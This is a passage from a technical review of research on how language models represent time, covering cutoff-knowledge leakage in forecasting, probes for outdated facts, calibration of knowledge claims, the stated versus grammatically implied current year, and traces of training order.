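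Reasoning models did much better than others on the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found the opposite for forecasting, but the two results are compatible. A model can work out that someone in 2018 would have expected the Olympics in 2020, while the probability it gives for some other event is still influenced by how that event turned out. In the forecasting study, telling nine models to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of the gap between their forecasts for events they had probably read about and events they could not have. Their written reasoning was little help in spotting the leak, since about 98% of it didn't explicitly mention anything after the assumed cutoff.

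A test from the Bank of Russia detects such leaks without establishing what a model knows. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. They told the models not to use knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. Then they supplied the same figures but gave the date as 15 February 2030. If a model follows the instruction, its 100 forecasts under the true date should look like its 100 forecasts under the fake one.

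Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed to keep later knowledge out of their forecasts. Given the figures for November 2008 with their true date, the models mostly expected a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. Given the same figures labelled 2030, they put more weight on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 often mentioned no real event from the years it was not supposed to use, and in those cases only comparing the responses for the two dates revealed the leak.

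Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a failure may have other causes, since a model might take the forecast date for the cutoff or respond to the date itself. When they compared different future dates, the forecasts usually differed much less, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. A second version of their test, with the cutoff set to the forecast date, also produced different forecasts. In Jia's audit, adding a date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic in all six models from 2026, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. Newer models may therefore be more prone to this leak.

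### Recognising that an answer has gone out of date

Some facts can change, such as who governs Pennsylvania, while others stay true, such as inflation having been 3.0% in June 2023. For a fact that can change, a model needs to recognise both whether it has an answer and whether that answer is still true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examines six models of up to 9 billion parameters for internal signs of this recognition. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's 2022 cutoff but had since left office.

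Researchers collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and labelled each fact by whether its answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict the label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.80–0.93 on facts kept out of its training. A model can be quite sure of an outdated name, and established methods based on the model's uncertainty or the apparent truth of its answer averaged 0.49–0.56.

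To rule out shortcuts, Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, because questions about later years more often concern changed facts. They also compared the probe with a baseline that predicted change from how often a fact had changed in the past. The baseline scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. In another test, they gave two models the same question about each fact that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

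This is good evidence that the activations help to predict change, but weaker evidence that the models recognise it. A model trained until September 2022 cannot have read about a governor who took office in 2023, so the probe must be using something that predicts a later change, such as how long the office-holder had already served. Each model also had its own probe, trained with labels for its own cutoff, so differences between the probes could explain some of the differences in score between the models.

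The probe could still be useful. In a simulation where a system could look up only a fifth of its answers, using the probe to choose which ones caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% using the record of past changes and 45% using the model's uncertainty about its first word. But in ordinary use nothing reads this signal, and the model keeps giving the old name.

### Ignorance, caution or the form of the question

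GPT-5 may disclaim facts it can answer because it has poor access to what it knows, because training made it cautious, or because of how FinDendro puts the question. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to separate the first explanation from the other two. It distinguishes sensitivity, how well claims separate right answers from wrong ones, from the criterion, how much evidence it takes to make a claim at all. If H is the share of correct answers that a model claims to know, and F the share of wrong answers that it claims to know, then

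d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 means that the claims are worthless, and a positive c means that the model is reluctant to claim knowledge.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used d′ to study trivia. They asked each question and, in a separate conversation, whether the model knew the answer. Their figures for GPT 5.2 can be set beside those for GPT-5 on the financial facts inside its knowledge window:

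| | GPT-5, financial facts | GPT 5.2, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it claims to know (H) | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong answers it claims to know (F) | 19% | 77% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The two models distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but GPT-5 under-claims knowledge of financial facts, while GPT 5.2 claims to know nearly all the trivia. The comparison is loose because the model versions and the kinds of question differ, but it suggests that GPT-5 under-claims largely because its threshold for claiming to know financial facts is high, not because it has unusually poor access to its own knowledge.

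Models' access to what they know is still far from perfect. A d′ of about 1 is moderate, and models contain information that their claims don't use. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that the probabilities four small models gave their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76–0.85. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a measure based on three models' internal states found on average 40% more factual knowledge than measures based on their outputs. Training can also remove some of this failure. Park and colleagues rewarded small open models for answering correctly and for judging correctly whether they knew the answer, and d′ rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to about 0.9–1.0. The improvement carried over to invented facts that the researchers had taught the model beforehand, so it probably reflects more than familiarity with trivia.

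Training can also produce caution without removing any knowledge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned models on a few hundred short reactions to ordinary events (such as a late bus), written as if by someone who felt incapable. On factual questions within their knowledge, these models answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a possible mechanism in Gemma 2. When the researchers strengthened an internal signal for unfamiliar names, the chat model refused nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. They had found the signal in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse based on a signal it already has.

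Trained caution is a plausible cause of GPT-5's reluctance over share prices, but there is no direct evidence for it because nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-5 with its base model. The reluctance could also come from pretraining, since people seldom claim to remember closing prices.

The form of the question matters. Changing "recall" to "predict" raised the share of facts that models claimed to know from 28% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 20% to 33% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 63% for Llama 3.3, but hardly affected GPT-5. Models also appear to know more in multiple choice than they would in free recall. A model might recognise $55.51 among four prices without being able to produce it, so it could fairly answer "I do not know this value" and still pick the right price as its best guess. Even a model that is 75% sure could reasonably decline to say that it knows. GPT-5 was 95% accurate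 on the facts it did claim to know, as one would expect if it applied a strict standard.

Some of the reluctance could be a preference for certain words. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models on a different decision, whether a proposed action was worth taking, and most said "Yes" too rarely. They then reversed the question for 16 of the models, so that "No" meant acting. Four of these had mainly been showing a preference for the word "No", while the other twelve were still reluctant to act. FinDendro has no such reversal, and although it shuffles its lettered answers, this removes only a bias towards a particular letter, not one towards options that admit ignorance. Qian and colleagues also ran each prompt only once and covered a single economy, and they note that free-form claims might behave differently.

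An inexpensive experiment would be to tell the model in the prompt how sure it must be before claiming knowledge, for instance at least 60%. If GPT-5 then claimed knowledge about as often as it answered correctly, the original wording would be the main cause of its underclaiming. If its claims hardly increased, caution or poor access to its own knowledge would be more likely. With an open model, a researcher could also give the same prompts to the base model and each later version. If disclaimers increased at some stage with no loss of accuracy, that would show when the model learned its caution.

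## The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

A model can treat a year as the present without naming it. If it continues "In 2022 there" with "will be", it is writing as though 2022 is in the future, whatever year it would state if asked. In work from August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues measured both the year models state and the year their verbs imply. They then looked inside a model for the source of each year and tried to change the two together.

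### Two ways to get a year out of a model

The associative current year comes from verb tense. The researchers give a model the prompt "In [year] there", put in one year after another, and record how probable five next words are. *Was* and *were* count as past, and *is*, *are* and *will* as present or future. The associative current year is the first year for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

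Present and future count together because English often uses one form for both. "In 2025 there is", for example, could continue with "an election scheduled". Few continuations escape the count, since the five words took over 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 base models tested. An invented model might give these figures:

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
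|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 2021 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Its associative current year is 2022. *Was* is still the most likely single word for that year, but the three present and future forms together have a higher total probability than the two past forms.

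The declarative current year is the year a model gives when prompted for the current year. The researchers measure it with ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for a base model or "As of today, what is the year?" for a model that follows instructions. They take the model's most probable answer to each prompt, average the ten years and round the result. If a model answers 2012 once, 2015 three times, 2020 four times and 2021 twice, the average is 2017.9, so its declarative year is 2018 even though none of its answers was 2018.

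### Verb tense as a guide to the pretraining cutoff

In base models, the associative year was close to the end of the pretraining data. A second version of the prompt added a month to give a finer date.

| Base model | End of training data | Associative year | Associative year and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 and 1.4 billion parameters | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
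| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| FalconRW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

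The associative year was off by 0.85 years on average, and the version with months was off by 0.75 years, or nine months. OLMo2-7B accounts for over half of the error in the version with months. Without it, the average would be under five months. The wording may contribute to the error, since "In 2023 November there" is odd English and similar phrases will be rare in training data.

The 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023, so a small average error is less impressive than it seems. Answering "2023" for every model would be off by 1.15 years on average. The measure does separate the two groups well. All five models with data to 2020 gave 2019 or 2020, and all eight with data to 2023 gave 2021 or later.

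Eight of the 13 associative years were too early and only one was too late, probably because there is little text about recent months. People write phrases like "in 2022 there will be" for years beforehand, but a dataset that ends in December 2023 includes only twelve months of text written after 2022 ended. Present and future verbs can therefore still outnumber past ones for 2022, the year all three Llama models gave.

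van Adrichem and colleagues compare the 0.85 years with the 2.71 of the perplexity method. The comparison is unfair to perplexity, mainly because that method dates only a model's Wikipedia text. Two details of the scoring widen the gap further:

- The associative error counts whole years and the perplexity error counts months. For a cutoff of September 2020, an associative year of 2020 scores as exactly right, but a perplexity date of March 2020 scores as six months off. Counted in whole years, the perplexity error falls to 2.4, and for the five models with data to 2020 it falls to zero, against 0.4 for verb tense.
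- The Wikipedia pages that Cheng and colleagues collected for the perplexity test end in April 2023. For a model with data to December 2023, the method could not have come closer than eight months.

Neither detail explains the newer models' errors of three to five years. Verb tense is the better guide to when the training text as a whole ends, because dated sentences appear in every kind of document, and old copies of encyclopedia pages contain only a small share of them.

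### The implied year follows the training data

Researchers can use OLMo2 to test where the associative year comes from, because its developer, Ai2, released the data and intermediate versions of the models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of base-model training. Ai2 first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. It then trained three copies of the model, each on 50 billion tokens of selected web pages, mathematics, academic papers and other sources, and averaged the copies.

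To see what year the text itself implied, van Adrichem and colleagues counted verbs in samples of each stage's data. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. A looser count included any sentence with both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They applied the same rule to the counts as to the models.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
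| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of sentences with both | 2017 | 2023 |

All four years moved later when the second stage of training began. In the models' checkpoints, the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage and between 2023 and 2024 in the second, then hardly changed during fine-tuning. For each copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, the second stage added little more than 1% to the text it had already been trained on, which was enough to move the associative year by two years.

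The first-stage result fits the dates of the web pages, which come from a collection described in *DataComp-LM* (2024) that covers Common Crawl from 2013 to 2022. The collection excludes later pages, partly to keep out text written by language models. The later year after the second stage is harder to explain, because the web pages there are a selection from the same collection. At least one new source is more recent, a copy of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from 30 September 2024, but it is a tiny part of the mixture. Since the counts also moved, something in the second-stage text favours a later year. The exact phrase may be so rare near the boundary that a few sentences determine the year.

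That Stack Exchange copy also matters for scoring OLMo2-7B. Ai2 gives the model's cutoff as December 2023, so an associative year of 2024 counts as a one-year error, even though some of the model's training text was written in 2024.

### How fine-tuning gives a model a year to state

Base models did not answer the direct question consistently. The table shows the declarative year for OLMo2 at each stage, with the standard deviation over the ten prompts and the average probability the model assigned to its answer.

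| OLMo2 model | Most frequent year in that stage's data | Declarative year | Probability of its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, first stage | 2008 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 7 billion, first stage | 2008 | 2016 ± 3.7 | 5.0% |
| 1 billion, second stage | 2010 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7 billion, second stage | 2010 | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 1 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 ± 0 | 60.0% |
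| 7 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 ± 0 | 52.5% |

OLMo2-7B's verbs changed tense at 2024, but at the end of pretraining it named years around 2016 as the current year. There is little reason to expect a base model to do better, because "Today, the year is" could open a document from any year, or a novel. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, and later stages of training changed little.

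Fine-tuning might have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the examples contain years. To separate the two, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B several times on altered copies of the same examples:

- With the examples unaltered, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 47.5%.
- With every example removed that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, it answered 2021 to every prompt that yielded a year (nine of the ten), with a probability of 19.0%.
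- With a constant added to or subtracted from every four-digit number, the declarative year moved by the same amount. They trained eight such models, aimed at years from 1988 to 2223. Seven gave exactly the target year and one was a year late.

So learning to answer questions is enough to make the model consistent, while the years in the examples determine which year it gives. It is unclear where the 2021 came from. It matches the model's associative year after the first stage of pretraining, but the remaining examples could also have contained clues to their date, such as names of recent software.

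In this data, 2023 is both the most common year and the last year, and the shifts moved both together. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model learns the most common year or the latest one. A researcher could test this by adding many examples about 2015 without changing the end date.

The year that a fine-tuned model states is evidence about its fine-tuning examples. For OLMo2, it matches the end of pretraining because the fine-tuning examples also date from 2023. These results suggest that a base model with data to 2025 would state 2023 if a developer fine-tuned it on examples from 2023. The most extreme of the shifted models stated that the year was 2223, but its verbs changed tense at 2022.

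### Looking for the two years inside the model

Agreement between two answers doesn't show that they have a common source, so van Adrichem and colleagues also intervened in OLMo2-7B while it was running. A model's activations for each token form a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. One experiment swapped a small part of that list between two prompts:

1. Run the model on "In 1960, there" and on "In 2040, there", and save the activations at the last token of each year.
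2. Choose one direction in the space of activations, that is, one weighted combination of all the numbers.
3. In the 1960 run, replace the amount of activation along that direction with the amount from the 2040 run. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether it now continues in the present or future tense instead of the past.

If v is the direction, as a list of numbers with length 1, the new activations are

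h_new = h_1960 + (v·h_2040 − v·h_1960) v.

For example, if each token had only two numbers, with h_1960 = (3, 5), h_2040 = (8, 1) and v = (1, 0), the result would be (8, 5). The first number comes from h_2040 and the second from h_1960.

The researchers used about 20,000 pairs of prompts, with years from 1000 to 4000, to train a search for the direction that best controlled the tense. They then tested it on 1,024 other pairs. From layer 4 to layer 22, a single direction at the year's last token controlled the tense. A random direction produced the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years called for the same tense. The search also failed completely in a model with random weights, so the search alone can't produce such a direction.

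They also tried activations from other kinds of prompt. Words that are not years, as in "In summary there", mostly had no effect. Numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", worked over 90% of the time in five early layers, but only 62% of the time by layer 18 and 15% by layer 24. So the early layers seem to represent any number that looks like a year, and later layers distinguish dates from arithmetic. The experiment shows how the model encodes the year it is reading, but it does not show a stored value for "now" that someone could read off. The point at which the tense changes may exist only in how later layers respond to that encoding.

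A second kind of experiment, the knockout, removes part of the computation. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers set the output of one kind of block to zero at one token, across five consecutive layers, and measured how much the answer changed. For verb tense, knocking out early layers at the year and late layers at the final token affected the answer most, which agrees with the swapping experiment. Knocking out the last digit of the year had a larger effect for future years than for past ones.

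Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the declarative year with four wordings, from "What is the current year?" to "Date today:", each in ten versions preceded by different examples. Results were similar across versions of the same wording, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between wordings. Often the most important token was the first, even if it had nothing to do with time, probably because language models generally direct spare attention there. They conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism and does not depend on the one behind verb tense.

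The tracing alone is weak support for the second half of that conclusion. In one task the model reads a year and produces a verb, while in the other it reads a question and produces a year, so the second prompt contains no year whose processing a knockout could disrupt. The tasks could depend on different tokens and still draw on a common estimate of the present. A more direct test is to change either the year the model states or the year its grammar implies, and see whether the other changes too.

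### A date in the prompt

The easiest way to change the year a model treats as current is to state a year in the system prompt, such as "The current year is 1975". Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for every year from 1900 to 2250. They tested two fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B, one of which was fine-tuned on examples with a date in the system prompt.

The version without such practice stated the year in the prompt 50.7% of the time. The version with practice did so 94.6% of the time and was off by less than half a year on average, but its associative year matched the prompt in only six of 351 cases (1.7%). In both versions, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, which told larger models to adopt earlier cutoffs, had suggested that they might follow such prompts better if fine-tuning included them. In this small model, doing so improved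 the stated year but not the verb tense.

Results for other models are more mixed. (For the trained version of OLMo2-1B, the paper's wider comparison gives slightly different figures from its text, and the table here uses the comparison.)

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 51.3% | 1.1% |
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a dated prompt | 94.0% | 2.0% |
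| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The paper heads these results with the claim that prompting fails across model families and scales. That seems too strong for Qwen3.5-27B, whose verbs changed tense at exactly the prompted year more than half the time. Counting only exact matches is also a strict test, because a model whose tense changed one year late for every target would score zero even though it had plainly used the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, the implied year matched the prompted year much more often than the stated year did, and in Qwen3.5-2B it matched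 slightly more often.

The low scores for the stated year also need careful interpretation, because the stated year is an average over ten prompts. If the target is 1950 and a model answers 1950 nine times but 2024 once, the average is about 1957 and the model fails. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters might score 29.6% because of occasional outliers like this or because it often ignores the date, and the percentages alone don't show which.

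Model size has no simple effect. Qwen3.5 gets worse at moving its implied year between 2 and 4 billion parameters, then much better at 27 billion. van Adrichem and colleagues link the general difficulty of shifting verb tense to a finding by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) that historical years form a smooth line inside models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues attribute such shapes to regularities in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are. The shape survives even if someone removes every sentence in which two months appear together, because many other words carry the same information about time. This makes it plausible that no small set of sentences determines a model's sense of time. But Karkada and colleagues altered the statistics a model learns from,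 which a prompt does not change, so their result is at most an analogy for why prompts fail.

### Changing the weights

Changing the weights gives more control. The eight models fine-tuned on shifted years show whether the new year also affects verb tense. The researchers also tried two methods of editing weights directly. ROME alters a single layer so that the model completes "The current year is" with a chosen year. MEMIT alters four layers to change many associations at once, here between years and tenses. For MEMIT, they used sentences such as "During [year] they" to avoid training on the test prompt. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

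| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit of the stated year | Edit of year and tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
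| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two edits are the best evidence that the year a model states and the year its grammar implies are separate. In all eight cases, each edit moved the year it was meant to change to within six years of the target and left the other year between 2020 and 2023. If both years came from one stored estimate of the present, at least one of the edits should have changed both.

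Fine-tuning on shifted years looks like a partial success. For 2029 and 2041, both years landed within a year of the target. The associative year also moved most of the way to 2058, though it would not move back before 2020. However, the associative year records only the first year at which present and future verbs win, and a model could reach the right year while getting many other tenses wrong. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore also computed the associative cross-entropy, the average over all years from 1900 to 2250 of

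−log P(correct tense),

where past is correct before the target year and present or future from then on. Zero is perfect, and a model that always gave the two tenses equal chances would score 0.69. The models aimed at 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, all worse than equal chances. Their verbs did not treat the target as the present in any dependable way. The models edited for year and tense scored between 0 and 0.10.

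That good score comes from training on what the test measures, since the edit covered most of the years between the old present and the new one. It doesn't show that anything else about the model's sense of time changed. A next step would be to apply both edits to one model. If it then gave the year as 2041 and wrote about 2040 in the past tense, one could test whether it also calculated people's ages correctly, which neither edit teaches.

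### Beyond one sentence in English

The choice of sentence does not matter much, as long as the sentence contains a year. For base models, six other prompts gave a similar change of tense, even one as strange as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried twelve sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and the same sentence with "is". The probability of both versions rose for years towards the end of the training data and then dropped sharply. This is clear evidence that the training data contained little about later years, but weaker evidence of a change of tense, because the past and present versions fell together.

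The signal disappears when the sentence doesn't include a year. The researchers wrote 29 prompts that name an event instead, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. Both OLMo2 models, before and after fine-tuning, preferred the past tense for events in every year from 2010 to 2028. Perhaps "During the Olympics, there" nearly always introduces a report of a past event, and the model follows that pattern without working out the date. But a general sense of the present should have made some difference here, and there was no visible difference.

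The models' factual answers did not point to a clear year either. On 54 questions about the most recent holder or host of something, such as the Nobel Peace Prize or the football World Cup, the base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The year whose facts a model uses may therefore differ from both the year it states and the year its grammar implies, and it can change without any mention of a date. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers from 2010, its score on that year's answers rose to as much as 2.8 times its former level. Measuring the stated and implied years before and after such training would show whether they change with the facts.

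The evidence from inside models comes only from OLMo2-7B, the edits were made only to OLMo2-1B, and the largest model in the prompting test has 27 billion parameters. Much larger models might more reliably match their verb tense to a date in the prompt, as Qwen3.5-27B sometimes did. They might also do better if they could write something first. Asai and colleagues found that having GPT-4o only restate its assumed cutoff before answering produced nearly all of their full method's gain on indirect questions. The tense test doesn't allow this step because it reads only the next word. To run the test on a closed model, a researcher could request the completion a hundred times for each year and count the verbs.

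All these prompts are in English, where almost every sentence about a year needs a tense. The test would transfer easily to Spanish, which has different verb forms for "there was" and "there will be". Mandarin verbs do not change form to mark time, so a researcher would have to use other signs, such as the words for "already" and "will". Comparing the two languages in one model would show whether the implied year is a property of the whole model or depends on the grammar of each language.

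## Evidence from controlled fine-tuning: traces of the order of learning

The year a model states and the year its verbs imply both depend on the dates in its training text. The order in which a model is trained on that text need not follow the calendar. Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so a model may be trained on text about a 2023 election long before text about a 1960 election. If its developer then fine-tunes it on Roman history, the last events it learns about are the oldest in its data. Training-order recency is how recently a model was trained on a piece of information, regardless of when the events happened.

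*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a study of how models update their knowledge, separates the effects of written dates and training order. It trains models on records about invented people, dated from 2000 to 2024. Each person's records appear in either chronological or shuffled order, with a year in every sentence, half of the sentences or none. Shuffled records with years give a model only the written dates as evidence of time, while chronological records without years give it only the order.

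A trace of the order in which a model learned its data could help it locate itself in time. If the model could detect that it learned the news of May 2026 only near the end of training, it could separate its fine-tuning data from its pretraining data. It could not do this from a list of remembered events.

### A model with a known order of learning

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether such a trace exists by controlling the order in which a model learned facts. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each person's name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not connect the facts with anything from pretraining. A training example might be a question about when sjdhf was born, with the answer "1st century BC". They divided the people into six similar groups of just over 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one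 group after another, using four examples per person and training for five epochs on each group.

They then gave the finished model a new question about each name, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", without an answer. Every invented name has three tokens, so the questions line up token by token. Any consistent difference between the activations for early and late names must come from the names and what the model learned about them.

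### Averages and probes

The first analysis compares whole groups:

1. Run the model on the question for each name, and save the activations at one token in one layer. The main results use the last token and layer 13 of 16.
2. Average the activations over all the names in each group.
3. Subtract the average for the first group from the average for the sixth. The result is a direction that points from early to late.
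4. Measure how far along this direction each of the six averages lies.

With only two numbers per activation and two names per group, three of the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Activations for two names | Average | Position from early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) and (3, 2) | (2, 3) | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 6) and (6, 4) | (4, 5) | 4 |
| 6 | (5, 1) and (11, 5) | (8, 3) | 8 |

The direction from the first average to the last is (6, 0), so only the first number of each pair affects position along it. The averages are in the right order, although one name from stage 3 (at 6) lies further along than one from stage 6 (at 5).

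In the real model, all six averages lay in training order, close to a straight line, in each of four runs with different invented names. The method largely fixes the positions of the first and last averages but not the four between them, and it used only two of the four runs to choose the direction. All six averages were in order even along the direction from the fifth to the sixth. A few were out of order along directions based on the first and second averages, or the second and third.

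The lines from the four runs were also roughly parallel, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues interpret as evidence that the direction already existed in Llama before they fine-tuned it. The line looks straight in one projection, but another projection of the same averages shows a slight curve. The second projection captures only about 1% of the variation in the activations, so the trace is small compared with everything else the model computes about a name.

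Because individual names overlap, the averages don't show whether anyone could date a single name. For that, the researchers trained linear probes. A probe of this kind takes the activations h for one name and computes

P(late) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. In the invented example, w = (1, 0) and b = −5 would give a name at (8, 3) a 95% chance of being late and a name at (2, 3) a 5% chance. The researchers chose w and b to fit 80% of the names from two stages and tested the probe on the other 20%. The language model had trained on all of these names, but the probe had never seen the test names, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

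| What the probe or model had to tell apart | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| First-stage and last-stage names | Over 90% |
| The same, after 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed | About 63% |
| First-stage and last-stage names, with phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" as names | About 80% |
| The same, after 30 more epochs on mixed data | About 60% |
| First-stage and last-stage names in Llama-3.1-8B | About 85% |
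| Which of two stages contained a particular training question | About 60% |
| Names from two stages, by the model's own answer after extra training | 79.8% |

Stages close together were harder to tell apart. The fifth and sixth were easier to separate than the first and second, so the trace becomes coarser for older material. The result was the same when the model saw five times as many different examples once each, so repetition was not necessary. Probe accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, used a model without fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels.

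These checks are strong evidence that the activations carry information about the order, but weaker evidence of how that information is encoded. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe can succeed by finding one useful combination among many unrelated features. The parallel lines are better evidence than the probes' accuracy that the runs share a direction.

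### A clock or a measure of familiarity

A name's position along the line could reflect when the model was first trained on it, when the model was last trained on it, or how thoroughly the model learned it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed the training to separate these possibilities.

They trained the model on one of the old groups again, as a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the most recent end, which rules out the time of first exposure as the explanation for the ordering. Groups that had originally followed it sometimes moved with it and ended up in reverse order. In another run, they trained one stage for 15 epochs instead of five, and its average moved further towards the recent end. Groups the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end, level with the oldest group or beyond it. The groups also fell in training order along a direction drawn from "never seen"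 to "seen".

The mixed training covered all six groups equally often and equally recently for 30 epochs, and nothing in it favored keeping them apart. The six averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order, which is hard to explain if the direction measures only the time since the last exposure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to erase a harmless distinction, but they leave the exact interpretation open.

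The model's familiarity with the names explains most of these results at least as well as a record of when it learned them. A model partly forgets early names while it trains on later ones, and repetition or longer training makes a name more familiar again. Sorting names by familiarity would give the right order here because every stage had the same length. It would fail if a long stage came before a short one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves expect a stage of 30 epochs followed by one of three to appear in the wrong order. The signal for unfamiliar names in *Do I Know This Entity?* may be a coarse version of this familiarity signal.

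Even detecting whether a model saw particular information in training is difficult. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on invented biographies until it correctly answered all 384 sampled training questions. A classifier then used the model's activations to predict whether a question concerned biographies in the training set, ones left out of it, or both. The classifier was right 67–69% of the time overall, but only about half the time on questions that mixed the two.

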